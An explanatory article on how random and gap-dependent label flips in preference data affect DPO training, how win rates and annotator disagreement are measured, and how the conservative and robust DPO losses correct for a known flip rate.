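# Learning from noisy human preference labels: label-flip experiments, win rates and how robustness is measured

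## Preference labels, flips and win rates: what these experiments consist of

Preference learning is a stage of language-model training that uses comparisons between responses. A person or an AI system reads two responses to the same prompt and labels one as better, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like that one. Some of the labels are wrong, and usually nobody knows which. To find out how much these errors matter, researchers deliberately add a known number of more wrong labels and measure how far the trained model's performance falls.

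These experiments all use preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For example, the prompt might be "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?", with "Six minutes, then cold water" as response A and "Twelve minutes" as response B. A careful labeller marks A as chosen. A label flip swaps the two labels, so that B becomes the chosen response, but doesn't change the text.

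### From a pair to a training loss

Most methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score, its reward *r(x, y)*, and that the difference between two rewards fixes the probability that a labeller prefers one response to the other:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

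The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If the six-minute answer has a reward 2 points above the twelve-minute answer, 88% of labels favour it. If the gap is only 0.2, 55% do. Under this model, some labels go against the better response, and more of them do when the two responses are close in reward.

A reward model is a network that learns to output such scores. Training adjusts it to minimise −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

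Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. They start from the same goal as the older procedure: raise the reward, but keep the language model π close to the SFT model, which is the pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. A constant β sets the price of drifting away. This problem has an exact solution, and solving it backwards for the reward gives

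$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term *Z(x)*, a sum over all possible responses, depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so *Z(x)* cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\text{rejected})}$$

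The quantity *m* is the margin, the difference between the scores that the language model implicitly gives to the two responses. (Some papers leave β out of the score and multiply by it afterwards, so margins from different papers may be on different scales.)

Suppose that, partway through training, the log-probability of the six-minute answer is 4 higher than under the SFT model, that of the twelve-minute answer is 3 lower, and β is 0.1. The margin *m* is then 0.1 × (4 + 3) = 0.7 and the loss is 0.40. With the label flipped, the margin is −0.7 and the loss is 1.10. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−*m*), which is 0.33 for the correct label and 0.67 for the flipped one. If the model already orders a pair correctly, a wrong label therefore produces a gradient about twice as large as the right label would, in the opposite direction.

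At the start of training, the model is identical to the SFT model, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight one half. A wrong label therefore contributes as much to the gradient as a correct one, but in the opposite direction. If a share ε of the labels on similar pairs is wrong, the net gradient is 1 − 2ε times what it would be with correct labels, which is 60% at ε = 20%, 20% at ε = 40%, and zero at ε = 50%.

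### The recipe

An experimenter begins with a preference dataset. The simpler option is to use a public dataset with its labels as released, including any errors. The alternative is to relabel every pair using a large reward model to define which response is better, so that the starting labels are correct by construction. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used this second method in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. It lets experimenters know the error rate exactly, but only relative to the reward model's labels.

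*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) makes the usual assumption about label flips, which is that each label is reversed with the same probability ε, below one half, whatever the pair contains. These are called random flips, or symmetric noise. *PLC-DPO* (2026) implements them in a typical way. It uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose labels come from ratings by GPT-4, and swaps the two responses in each pair with probability 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30. It uses one random seed for all the training methods it compares, so at a given flip rate every method trains on the same corrupted pairs. The data are not relabeled first, so even with no flips injected, the original labels may contain errors.

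Then the experimenter trains one model for each flip rate and holds everything else fixed. When no SFT model is available for a dataset, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. If an experimenter flips the labels before that step, the model also learns to imitate responses that should have been rejected, so the flips harm both stages of training, whereas later flips harm only the preference stage. Two papers can both report "20% flips with DPO" but differ in whether they flipped the labels before or after SFT.

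The trained model now writes responses to test prompts it has not seen, and a judge compares each with a reference response. The judge may be a person, a language model or a reward model. The reference may be a human-written text, the chosen response in the dataset or, as in Gao and colleagues' study, the SFT model's own output. With *W* wins and *T* ties over *N* prompts, the win rate is

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{N}$$

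If a tie counts as half a win, a win rate of 50% means the model and the reference are equally good. Under other conventions, equally good models can have a different win rate when there are ties. Gao and colleagues count only strict wins. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, reports a "win-tie rate", which counts ties as full wins. If a model wins on 40 of 100 prompts, ties on 30 and loses on 30, its win rate is 55% with half credit, 40% with strict wins and 70% as a win-tie rate.

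Ties are rare when a reward model gives each response a decimal score, but they can be common when a language model is the judge. This is because a standard precaution is to query the judge twice, with the two responses in opposite orders, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) do this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

The last step is to plot the score against the injected flip rate, which gives a sensitivity curve. The left end of the curve is the baseline, the same training with no injected flips. Papers in this literature often call it "clean" (or clean-label DPO, where the method is DPO). Each point on the curve requires at least one full training run. Gao and colleagues trained five to ten times per point with different random seeds to draw error bars.

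### How often labels disagree

The existing error rate, the share of labels that are wrong before any are flipped, is the least certain number in these experiments. Gao and colleagues put the share of noisy pairs at 20 to 40%, where a noisy label is one that disagrees with a ground truth, such as a domain expert's preference. They support this range with a table of published figures. The table lists 19 to 37% for human labels on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots, and the paper attributes this figure to crowd workers. It lists 15% to about 41% for labels from AI systems, depending on the dataset, and 21 to 37% for labels from reward models.

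The underlying study supports a narrower claim, because it measured how often two judges differ, and neither judge is a gold standard. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, whom they describe as more skilled than average crowd workers. On the first turn of MT-Bench, pairs of labellers agreed on 81% of comparisons when only votes without ties counted, and on 63% when ties counted too. Subtracting these figures from 100 gives 19 and 37, which is almost certainly where the range comes from. GPT-4 and humans agreed on 85% and 66%, and the same subtraction gives the table's 15 to 34% for AI labels on MT-Bench. The two ends of each range also measure different things, because counting ties allows three verdicts instead of two, so judges who answer at random agree a third of the time instead of half.

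A disagreement rate generally overstates the error rate, because two labellers disagree when only one of them is wrong. In the egg example, each labeller is wrong with probability 12%, so two labellers disagree with probability 2 × 0.12 × 0.88, or 21%. By the same formula, a disagreement rate of 19% implies that each labeller is wrong about 11% of the time. These calculations hold if one response really is better, all pairs are equally hard and labellers err independently. If labellers share a bias, for instance towards longer answers, they make the same mistakes, and the disagreement rate understates the error rate.

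Agreement also depends heavily on which responses people compare. In Rafailov and colleagues' human study of summaries, raters agreed with each other 65% of the time when the two systems were close in quality and 87% of the time when one was much worse, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

Newer figures are similar. *TaP* (2025), on automatic generation of preference data, reports human agreement close to 80% on 300 sampled pairs, compared with a usual range of 60 to 75%. Its AI annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which could mean that they are more accurate or only that they are more alike. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. Unanimity can be this low even when each annotator usually picks the more common label. With two possible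 labels, five independent annotators who each picked it 76% of the time would all agree on about a quarter of the items.

One person's judgments also vary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs a second time after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Where the original preference had been slight, they did so in 17 out of 29, which is hardly better than chance in a sample this small. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks at numerical ratings in several datasets. In PRISM, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar-prompt pairs they had rated, and in PluriHarms on roughly a third.

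Filtering annotations can make a dataset's published agreement much higher, so the published figure is a poor guide to how readily people agreed in the first place. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for their dataset. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, penalises distant disagreements most and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They collected three to five annotations per pair, kept the three that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those lay far apart. The predecessor dataset, which was filtered similarly, scores 0.878. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept every annotation of the related HelpSteer2 data and obtained 0.389. Part of that gap may come from the form of the question, since HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately.

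### Disagreement and error

Zhang and colleagues then asked why annotators disagree. They used HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They selected the pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, leaving out those where everyone's preference was slight or absent. The selected pairs made up 24% of HelpSteer2 and 39% of MultiPref. The researchers read samples of them and assigned causes, often several to one pair. The most common cause was how much detail people wanted, which was involved in 44% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements and 38% of those in MultiPref. Factual errors, hallucinations or broken output were involved in only 24% and 14%, and underspecified prompts in about a fifth.

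The egg pair is of the rarer kind, where one choice is wrong. A labeller who marks "Twelve minutes" has made a mistake, because the yolk will be hard. If response B had been a correct answer of 200 words with notes on altitude and egg size, some readers would want it and others would not, and neither group would be wrong. A training method that treats the minority's labels as noise would then favour the majority's taste. This matters for flip experiments because an injected flip on a clear pair creates a real error, whereas much of the "noise" already in a dataset consists of labels on pairs where neither choice is wrong.

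Counting actual errors requires some other standard, usually a model. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model scored the rejected response above the chosen one in 25% of pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of human-labelled dialogues, and in 20% of pairs from TL;DR, a summarisation dataset. The researchers flipped those labels and trained with DPO on both the original and the flipped versions. With the flips, the win rate against the SFT model rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. The HH-RLHF result suggests that the flips corrected more labels than they made wrong. If so, more than half of the flipped labels had been wrong, and the dataset's error rate was above 12.5% even before counting errors the model missed. The TL;DR difference is too small to be strong evidence.

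Yeh and Li's results suggest that not every such disagreement is an error. They formed a committee of six public reward models, flipped each label that a majority of the committee opposed, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO. On the Anthropic data, the average score from a separate reward model rose from 6.00 to 7.01. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it fell from 6.32 to 3.18. Removing the disputed pairs instead of flipping their labels raised the score on all four datasets in the study, as one would expect if many of those pairs were ambiguous rather than mislabeled.

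*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited HH-RLHF and found plain errors. It selected test pairs whose labels conflicted with those of similar prompts and had an AI system judge them. Where that system judged the human label wrong, language models trained on preferences also disagreed with the label 73 to 83% of the time. This rose to 87 to 95% where AI systems from three different families all agreed that the label was wrong. These models may favour the same kinds of response, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. An existing error rate of a quarter for a dataset such as HH-RLHF is therefore a plausible working value rather than a measured one.

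### Adding flips to the errors already there

Injected flips do not simply add to existing errors, because some of them land on labels that were already wrong and put them right. Let *a* be the existing error rate and *b* the injected flip rate. After injection a label is wrong in two cases: it was wrong and nobody flipped it, with probability *a*(1 − *b*), or it was right and the experimenter flipped it, with probability *b*(1 − *a*). The total error rate *t* is the sum:

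$$t = a(1-b) + b(1-a), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad 1 - 2t = (1-2a)(1-2b)$$

The second form follows by multiplying out and is easier to reason with. The factor 1 − 2*t* is the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones, which also determined the net pull at the start of DPO training. Each source of error multiplies this difference by its own factor.

If 1,000 preference pairs have an existing error rate of 25%, 250 labels are wrong. When the experimenter flips 200 labels (20%) at random, this corrects about 50 wrong labels and introduces about 150 new errors. That leaves about 250 − 50 + 150 = 350 wrong labels, or 35%. Flipping 40% instead gives an expected error rate of 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 45%.

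| Injected flip rate | Total error, none existing | Total error, 10% existing | Total error, 25% existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 30% |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 35% |
| 30% | 30% | 34% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 42% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, each percentage point of injected flips raises the total error rate by only half a point. The same position on a sensitivity curve's horizontal axis can therefore correspond to different total error rates on different datasets. Injecting 0 to 40% flips produces total error rates of 0 to 40% if the starting labels are correct, but 25 to 45% if a quarter are wrong. A method may look robust on the second dataset partly because the original label errors had already done most of the damage to its baseline performance.

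The formula assumes that the flips are independent of the existing errors. Random flips are independent even if the existing errors cluster in close pairs, because the experimenter flips every label with the same probability. Flips that depend on the content of a pair may violate the assumption. With 25% existing errors and 20% injected flips, the total would be 45% if every flip changed a correct label and 5% if every flip changed a wrong one.

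"Altering" or "corrupting" a share of the labels can mean either flipping them or redrawing them at random. A redrawn label comes out the same as before half the time, so redrawing 40% of the labels flips only 20% of them. On the dataset with 25% existing errors, the total error rate is then 35%, instead of the 45% that results from flipping 40%. Redrawing every label is equivalent to a flip rate of 50%, which leaves no information in the labels, whereas flipping every label keeps all the information but reverses each preference.

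## Noise added to labels of known direction: Google's 2024 study

Gao and colleagues at Google used a reward model to define the correct labels, which avoided uncertainty about errors already in the data. Later papers often cite their study as evidence that preference training is highly sensitive to wrong labels, but its best-known number applies only to the highest noise rates.

### One reward model as both truth and judge

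The study covers two tasks: summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and writing the assistant's next reply in dialogues from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. For each task, the researchers trained a reward model on the dataset's human-labelled pairs, using T5-XXL, the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

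The researchers tested a much smaller model, a T5-Large with 770 million parameters, which they first fine-tuned into an SFT model. For each prompt, the SFT model generated eight responses, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. In each pair, the correct label favours the response with the higher gold score. They then flipped a chosen share of the labels and trained the SFT model on the resulting data with DPO. Finally, they had both the trained model and the SFT model answer held-out prompts, and used the gold reward model to determine the winners.

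The labels contain no errors by the gold model's standard before any are flipped, so the injected flip rate is also the total error rate. But the gold model was trained on human labels that contain errors, and reward models get 21 to 27% of TL;DR pairs wrong in Gao and colleagues' table of published figures.

Using the gold reward model both to label the training data and to judge the results hides its mistakes. If it overrates long summaries, the correct labels favour them, DPO teaches the small model to write them, and the judge scores them highly. The win rate therefore measures how well the trained model learns the gold model's preferences from noisy labels. That is a fair way to study noise, but a win rate of 80% doesn't mean that people would prefer the output 80% of the time.

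### Three sources of wrong labels

Let Δ be the gap between the gold scores of the better and the worse response. The three noise sources differ in how the chance of a wrong label depends on Δ:

$$P_{\text{random}}(\text{wrong}) = n, \qquad P_{\text{stochastic}}(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(-\Delta/\gamma), \qquad P_{\text{Gaussian}}(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\delta}\right)$$

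Random noise consists of random flips with probability *n*. Stochastic noise imitates people who are unsure about close calls. The temperature γ sets how unsure they are: at a low temperature only near-ties go wrong, and at a very high one every label is a coin toss. Gaussian noise imitates a reward model that approximates the true preferences imperfectly. It adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation δ to each gold score and labels the pair by the altered scores, so the label is wrong when the two errors together outweigh the gap. (Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the factor √2 appears because two independent errors are involved.)

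For random noise, *n* is the error rate itself. For the other two sources, the rate depends on how wide the gaps in the data are. The researchers took 1,000 training examples and raised γ or δ in steps of 0.01 until the share of wrong labels reached the target. They did this for every target from 5% to 50%, in steps of five points. Some of the resulting settings were:

| Target noise rate | γ, summaries | δ, summaries | γ, dialogue | δ, dialogue |
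|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 1.75 | 2.90 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| 40% | 3.90 | 6.50 | 2.45 | 4.00 |
| 45% | 8.00 | 13.00 | 4.95 | 8.75 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At the 20% setting for summaries, stochastic noise mislabels 44% of pairs with a gap of 0.2 but only about 1% of pairs with a gap of 4. Random noise mislabels 20% of pairs at either gap.

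The stochastic and Gaussian sources are almost the same thing. A logistic curve and a normal curve nearly coincide if the normal curve's standard deviation is about 1.7 times the logistic curve's scale, and below the 50% target every δ is 1.6 to 1.8 times the matching γ. The study therefore compares two kinds of noise rather than three: errors spread evenly over all pairs, and errors concentrated in close ones. (The ratio also suggests that δ was in practice the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, without the √2. With the formula as printed, a gap of 1 at the 20% setting for summaries would give 32% wrong labels under Gaussian noise and 25% under stochastic noise, and the two sources could hardly both average 20%. This doesn't affect the results, because the researchers tuned each setting to a measured rate, but anyone who reuses the values should check the rate they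 produce.)

The study's noise-free labels are artificial, because they always favour the response with the higher gold score, however small the gap, and no group of human labellers would be that consistent. At γ = 1, stochastic noise is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with the gold scores as rewards. Interpolating between the published settings gives a noise rate of about 21% for summaries and 29% for dialogue at this value. If the gold model's scores predict human choices well, people labelling these pairs would disagree with it at about those rates.

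### Flat at first, then steep

Win rates fell as noise rose, on both tasks and for all three sources. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the SFT model more than half the time at 45% noise, when 55% of labels were correct, but less than half the time at 50%.

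At 50% noise the labels contain no information, but training on them still changes the model's weights, and arbitrary changes to a working model are more likely to harm it than improve it. This is probably why training on these labels left the model worse than no preference training at all. A curve that starts flat must therefore fall steeply at the end, because any lead over the SFT model that remains at 40% noise has to disappear by 50%.

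The curve's error bars are 95% confidence intervals. They extend 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean with five runs per point, and 0.72 with ten. The steep drop is unlikely to be due to the choice of random seeds, because it appears on both tasks and with every noise source.

The evidence is weaker for the paper's other conclusion, that the noise rate matters and the noise type does not. This conclusion is based on finding no significant differences between the three sources. Five to ten runs can easily miss a difference of a few points, and two of the sources were nearly identical. Later experiments with flips that depend on the pair found that the noise type does matter.

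### How the headline figure lost its range

The paper's abstract says that 10 more percentage points of noise "can lead to" a 30-point drop in win rate. Only the results section mentions that this is the top of the range for noise above 40%. Two later papers repeat the figure in their introductions without saying at what noise level it holds. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a more robust training method, says that a 10% increase in noise may cause a 30% decrease in DPO's win rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure as a reason to model label flips.

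Gao and colleagues' figure of a 30-point drop in win rate for 10 more points of noise does not hold as a general rule, even in their own study. If it did, a model that won every comparison after training on perfect labels would win only 40% at 20% noise, and would have done better with no preference training. They still found a win rate above 50% at 45% noise.

Both papers also write "%" where the original has percentage points. A literal 10% increase from a noise rate of 40% would give 44%, not 50%, and a literal 30% decrease from a win rate of 80% would give 56%, not 50%.

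The omission matters because typical datasets have noise rates outside the steep part of the curve. Gao and colleagues' estimate of the noise in existing data starts at 20%, and on their curve, an increase from 20% to 30% would lower the win rate by less than 10 points.

### Remedies: regularization failed, filtering sometimes worked

The researchers then tried to limit the damage, first with stronger regularization, which restricts how closely a model can fit its training data. They raised β, which sets DPO's penalty for drifting from the SFT model, above its usual 0.5. This generally didn't help, and with random and stochastic noise on the summarization task it sometimes lowered the win rate. They also raised the dropout rate, the share of the network's units switched off at random at each training step, from its usual 0.1. This made the results significantly worse.

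One likely reason is that neither method distinguishes right labels from wrong ones. A higher β limits how much the model learns from both, and keeps it close to the SFT model, which it is compared against in the evaluation. Two models that write nearly the same responses will each win about half the time.

Filtering worked better. For each pair, the researchers calculated a confidence that the better response really is better:

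$$c = \sigma(\Delta)$$

They then kept only the pairs with *c* above a threshold and did not replace the ones they removed. A threshold of 0.5 keeps every pair, while 0.8 keeps only those with a gap above ln 4, or about 1.39. Each increase of 0.1 in the threshold removed almost 20% of the pairs, and a threshold of 0.8 removed more than half.

With stochastic and Gaussian noise, filtering at a threshold of 0.8 significantly improved the win rate on both tasks at every noise rate. Filtering didn't help with random noise. A threshold of 0.99 left so little data that performance suffered with every type of noise.

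Removing pairs with narrow gaps lowers the noise rate only if errors are more common among those pairs. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 pairs have wrong labels, and half of the pairs have wide gaps and half have narrow ones. If the errors are random, about 100 are in each half, so removing the narrow half leaves about 100 errors among 500 pairs, still 20%. If 170 of the errors are in the narrow half, removing it leaves 30 errors among 500 pairs, or 6%. The researchers measured the noise rate before and after filtering and found that it stayed the same for random noise and fell for the other two types.

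Filtering didn't help with random noise, so the gains with the other two types probably come from removing wrong labels. If pairs with wide gaps were better training material whatever their labels, filtering should have helped with random noise too.

Filtering has an unrealistic advantage in this test because the confidence comes from the gold reward model, which also defines the right answers and is used to evaluate the result. No one has such a model in practice. Liang and colleagues object that the method needs an additional reward model, which requires more computation and may be wrong in some domains. The filter is also restricted, because it uses only the size of the gap between the gold scores and ignores the label. Anyone who had those scores could find every flip, including random ones, by checking whether the label favours the lower-scoring response. The failure on random noise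 is therefore a limitation of filtering by gap size, and is little evidence about methods that compare each label with a model's prediction.

### Newer and larger models

The T5 models were already an older design in 2024, and Gao and colleagues tested only DPO. They expected their findings to extend to other methods and models but left others to confirm this. Later research supports the flat start of the curve better than the steep part at the end, partly because few studies inject enough noise to reach the steep part.

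The closest match is *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model about ten times the size of T5-Large, with DPO and two related losses. They chose datasets with fairly clean labels, flipped 0 to 50% of the labels in steps of five percentage points, and averaged the results over ten runs. Each dataset tests whether the model can tell statements that fit a trait from statements that don't.

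For one trait, a willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between parties who never communicate), accuracy on held-out examples stayed high over a wide range of noise and then dropped steeply. For another, a desire to remove safety precautions, accuracy soon began to decline almost linearly as noise increased. Im and Li attribute the difference to how far apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement are. The distance between their averages was 18.3 for the first trait and 5.1 for the second.

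Noise tolerance also depended on the backbone. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had the widest separation on both traits and tolerated noise best, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B had the narrowest and tolerated it worst. In simulations, more training data also lengthened the flat part of the curve. The flat-then-steep shape therefore depends on how easily the backbone separates good from bad and on the number of training examples, so it isn't a fixed property of DPO. These experiments measure classification accuracy and don't assess the quality of generated text.

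In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did evaluate a model's written responses. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained model's responses with a reference response. They also trained a small image network on the artificial task of choosing the larger of two handwritten digits. For this task they compared several losses, including the logistic loss that DPO uses and a "ramp" loss, which is capped so that a badly fitting label can't dominate training.

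| Task and loss | Score | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, DPO | Win rate | 84.5 | – | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | Win rate | 60.3 | – | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| Digits, logistic loss | Accuracy | 89.8 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
| Digits, ramp loss | Accuracy | 92.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

On the language tasks, DPO lost about five points between 0 and 40% flips, a much gentler decline than in the T5 study, even allowing for existing errors. If a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels were already wrong, going from 30 to 40% flips raised the total error rate from 40 to 45%. DPO lost 1.9 points over that step, while the T5 models lost 20 to 30 points per 10 points of noise in that range of error rates.

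The two win rates aren't equivalent, though, because Nishimori and colleagues compare the output with a fixed reference. If the model could already beat that reference before DPO, its win rate would stay high however little it learned from DPO. They used their ten random seeds to generate responses, so the variation across seeds doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

On the digit task, the choice of loss changed the shape of the accuracy curve even though the data stayed the same. With the logistic loss, accuracy fell almost linearly, by seven to nine points at every step. With the ramp loss, it fell by two to five points per step up to 30% noise and by 11 points at the last step. A plausible explanation is that 100 epochs (passes through the data) gave the network enough time to memorise wrong labels under the logistic loss. Language models usually train on preference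 pairs for one to three epochs, so they have less opportunity to memorise wrong labels.

One more epoch of training may change how win rates fall as label noise rises. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback at four flip rates from 0 to 30% and compared its output with that of clean-label DPO trained for two epochs. After one epoch, DPO's win rates were 37.8, 33.6, 30.1 and 26.4%, a nearly linear decline. After two epochs they were 50.0, 45.9, 41.7 and 34.5%, with the largest drop at the end. That last drop could be chance, since there were only three seeds and the standard deviation at the third flip rate was 1.8 points. Each step in both series lowers the win rate by less than 10 points, which fits the T5 results below 30% noise.

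*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also uses summarization and helpful dialogue and measures win rates against the SFT model. It tests only 0, 20 and 40% flips, so it doesn't cover flip rates above 40%, where the T5 models lost most of their advantage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests up to 50% flips, but with reward models. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 10% flips. For DeBERTa, the smaller of its two models, accuracy stayed above 61% up to 30% flips and reached chance only at 50%.

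## Correcting the loss for a known flip rate: robust DPO

A training method can keep every pair and change the loss instead of filtering out suspect pairs. This requires knowing how common wrong labels are, but not which labels are wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues at Microsoft Research India compared two such corrections for DPO: conservative DPO, which weakens the effect of every label, and their own robust DPO, which strengthens it.

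### Two corrections

Both methods assume random flips at a known rate ε below one half. Let *m* be the margin of a pair as labelled, so its DPO loss is *L(m)* = −log σ(*m*). With the opposite label, the margin would be −*m* and the loss would be *L(−m)*.

Conservative DPO comes from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO. It takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{cons}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m)$$

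This is label smoothing, a standard technique in classification. At ε = 20%, training treats each label as having an 80% chance of being right.

Robust DPO starts from a requirement: averaged over the possible flips, the loss on a noisy label should equal the DPO loss on the correct one. Suppose that *m* is the margin for the correct label, and let *A* be the new loss on that label and *B* the new loss on the flipped one. The requirement is then (1 − ε)*A* + ε*B* = *L(m)*. It must also hold for a pair whose correct order is the reverse, which gives ε*A* + (1 − ε)*B* = *L(−m)*. Solving these two equations for *A* gives

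$$L_{\text{rob}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

and *B* is the same expression with *m* and −*m* exchanged. To confirm that the loss is unbiased, average it over the flips:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{rob}}(m) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{rob}}(-m) = \frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big]L(m) + \big[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big]L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = L(m)$$

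The *L(−m)* terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, which cancels the denominator.

Suppose ε is 20% and the model gives the better response a 0.8 probability of being preferred. The ordinary DPO loss is 0.223 if the label is correct and 1.609 if it is flipped. The robust loss is −0.239 on the correct label and 2.072 on the flipped one. Since 80% of labels are correct, its average is 0.8 × (−0.239) + 0.2 × 2.072 = 0.223, which equals the clean DPO loss. The conservative loss is 0.500 on the correct label and 1.332 on the flipped one, which averages 0.667. Uncorrected DPO averages 0.500, so the conservative loss is further from the clean loss on average than the uncorrected one.

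The proof applies to a fixed model, but training picks the model that best fits these particular labels. Because the robust loss has no lower limit, a model flexible enough to memorise individual pairs can keep lowering it by fitting the wrong labels ever more strongly. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their theory by limiting the size of the model's parameters.

The robust DPO paper also considers the exact likelihood of a noisy label, −log((1 − ε)σ(*m*) + εσ(−*m*)), and rejects it because it is biased too. Averaged over noisy labels, this loss differs from the clean loss but has its minimum in the same place, so with enough data it would lead to the same model. The bias is therefore a weaker objection than it sounds. The loss also can't exceed −log ε, or 1.61 at 20% flips, which limits the harm from any one flipped label. The paper's experiments don't include this loss.

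### What happens to flipped pairs

For the logistic loss, *L(−m)* = *L(m)* + *m*. Substituting this into the two formulas shows that each correction only adds a multiple of the margin to the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{cons}}(m) = L(m) + \varepsilon m, \qquad L_{\text{rob}}(m) = L(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

Conservative DPO and robust DPO therefore each change DPO's weight on a pair's gradient only by a constant. The weight is σ(−*m*) in DPO, σ(−*m*) − ε in conservative DPO, and σ(−*m*) + ε/(1 − 2ε) in robust DPO. Robust DPO is thus label smoothing with a negative rate, which is −1/3 when ε is 20%.

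The table continues the example with 20% flips and a model probability of 0.8. The net push is the average effect per pair in the right direction, counting flipped labels as negative.

| Training | Weight on a correct label | Weight on a flipped label | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label DPO | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |
| DPO on noisy labels | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
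| Robust DPO | 0.53 | 1.13 | 0.20 |

Robust DPO gives each flipped pair a weight of 1.13, compared with 0.80 in DPO, so it pushes the model harder in the wrong direction on those pairs. It doesn't detect which labels are flipped, and it adds the same constant to the weight of every pair. This works on average because there are four times as many correctly labelled pairs as flipped ones.

At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the gradients of the three losses point in the same direction and differ only in size. With 20% flips, every pair has a weight of 0.50 under DPO, 0.30 under conservative DPO and 0.83 under robust DPO. The directions begin to differ as the margins grow.

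The losses also train the model towards different probabilities. On pairs where one response is plainly better, DPO with 20% flips stops when the model gives that response an 80% probability of being preferred, because 80% of the labels favour it. Conservative DPO stops at 68%, because smoothing has the same average effect as flipping another 20% of the labels, which brings the total error rate to 32% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). Robust DPO continues towards 100%, as DPO does with clean labels.

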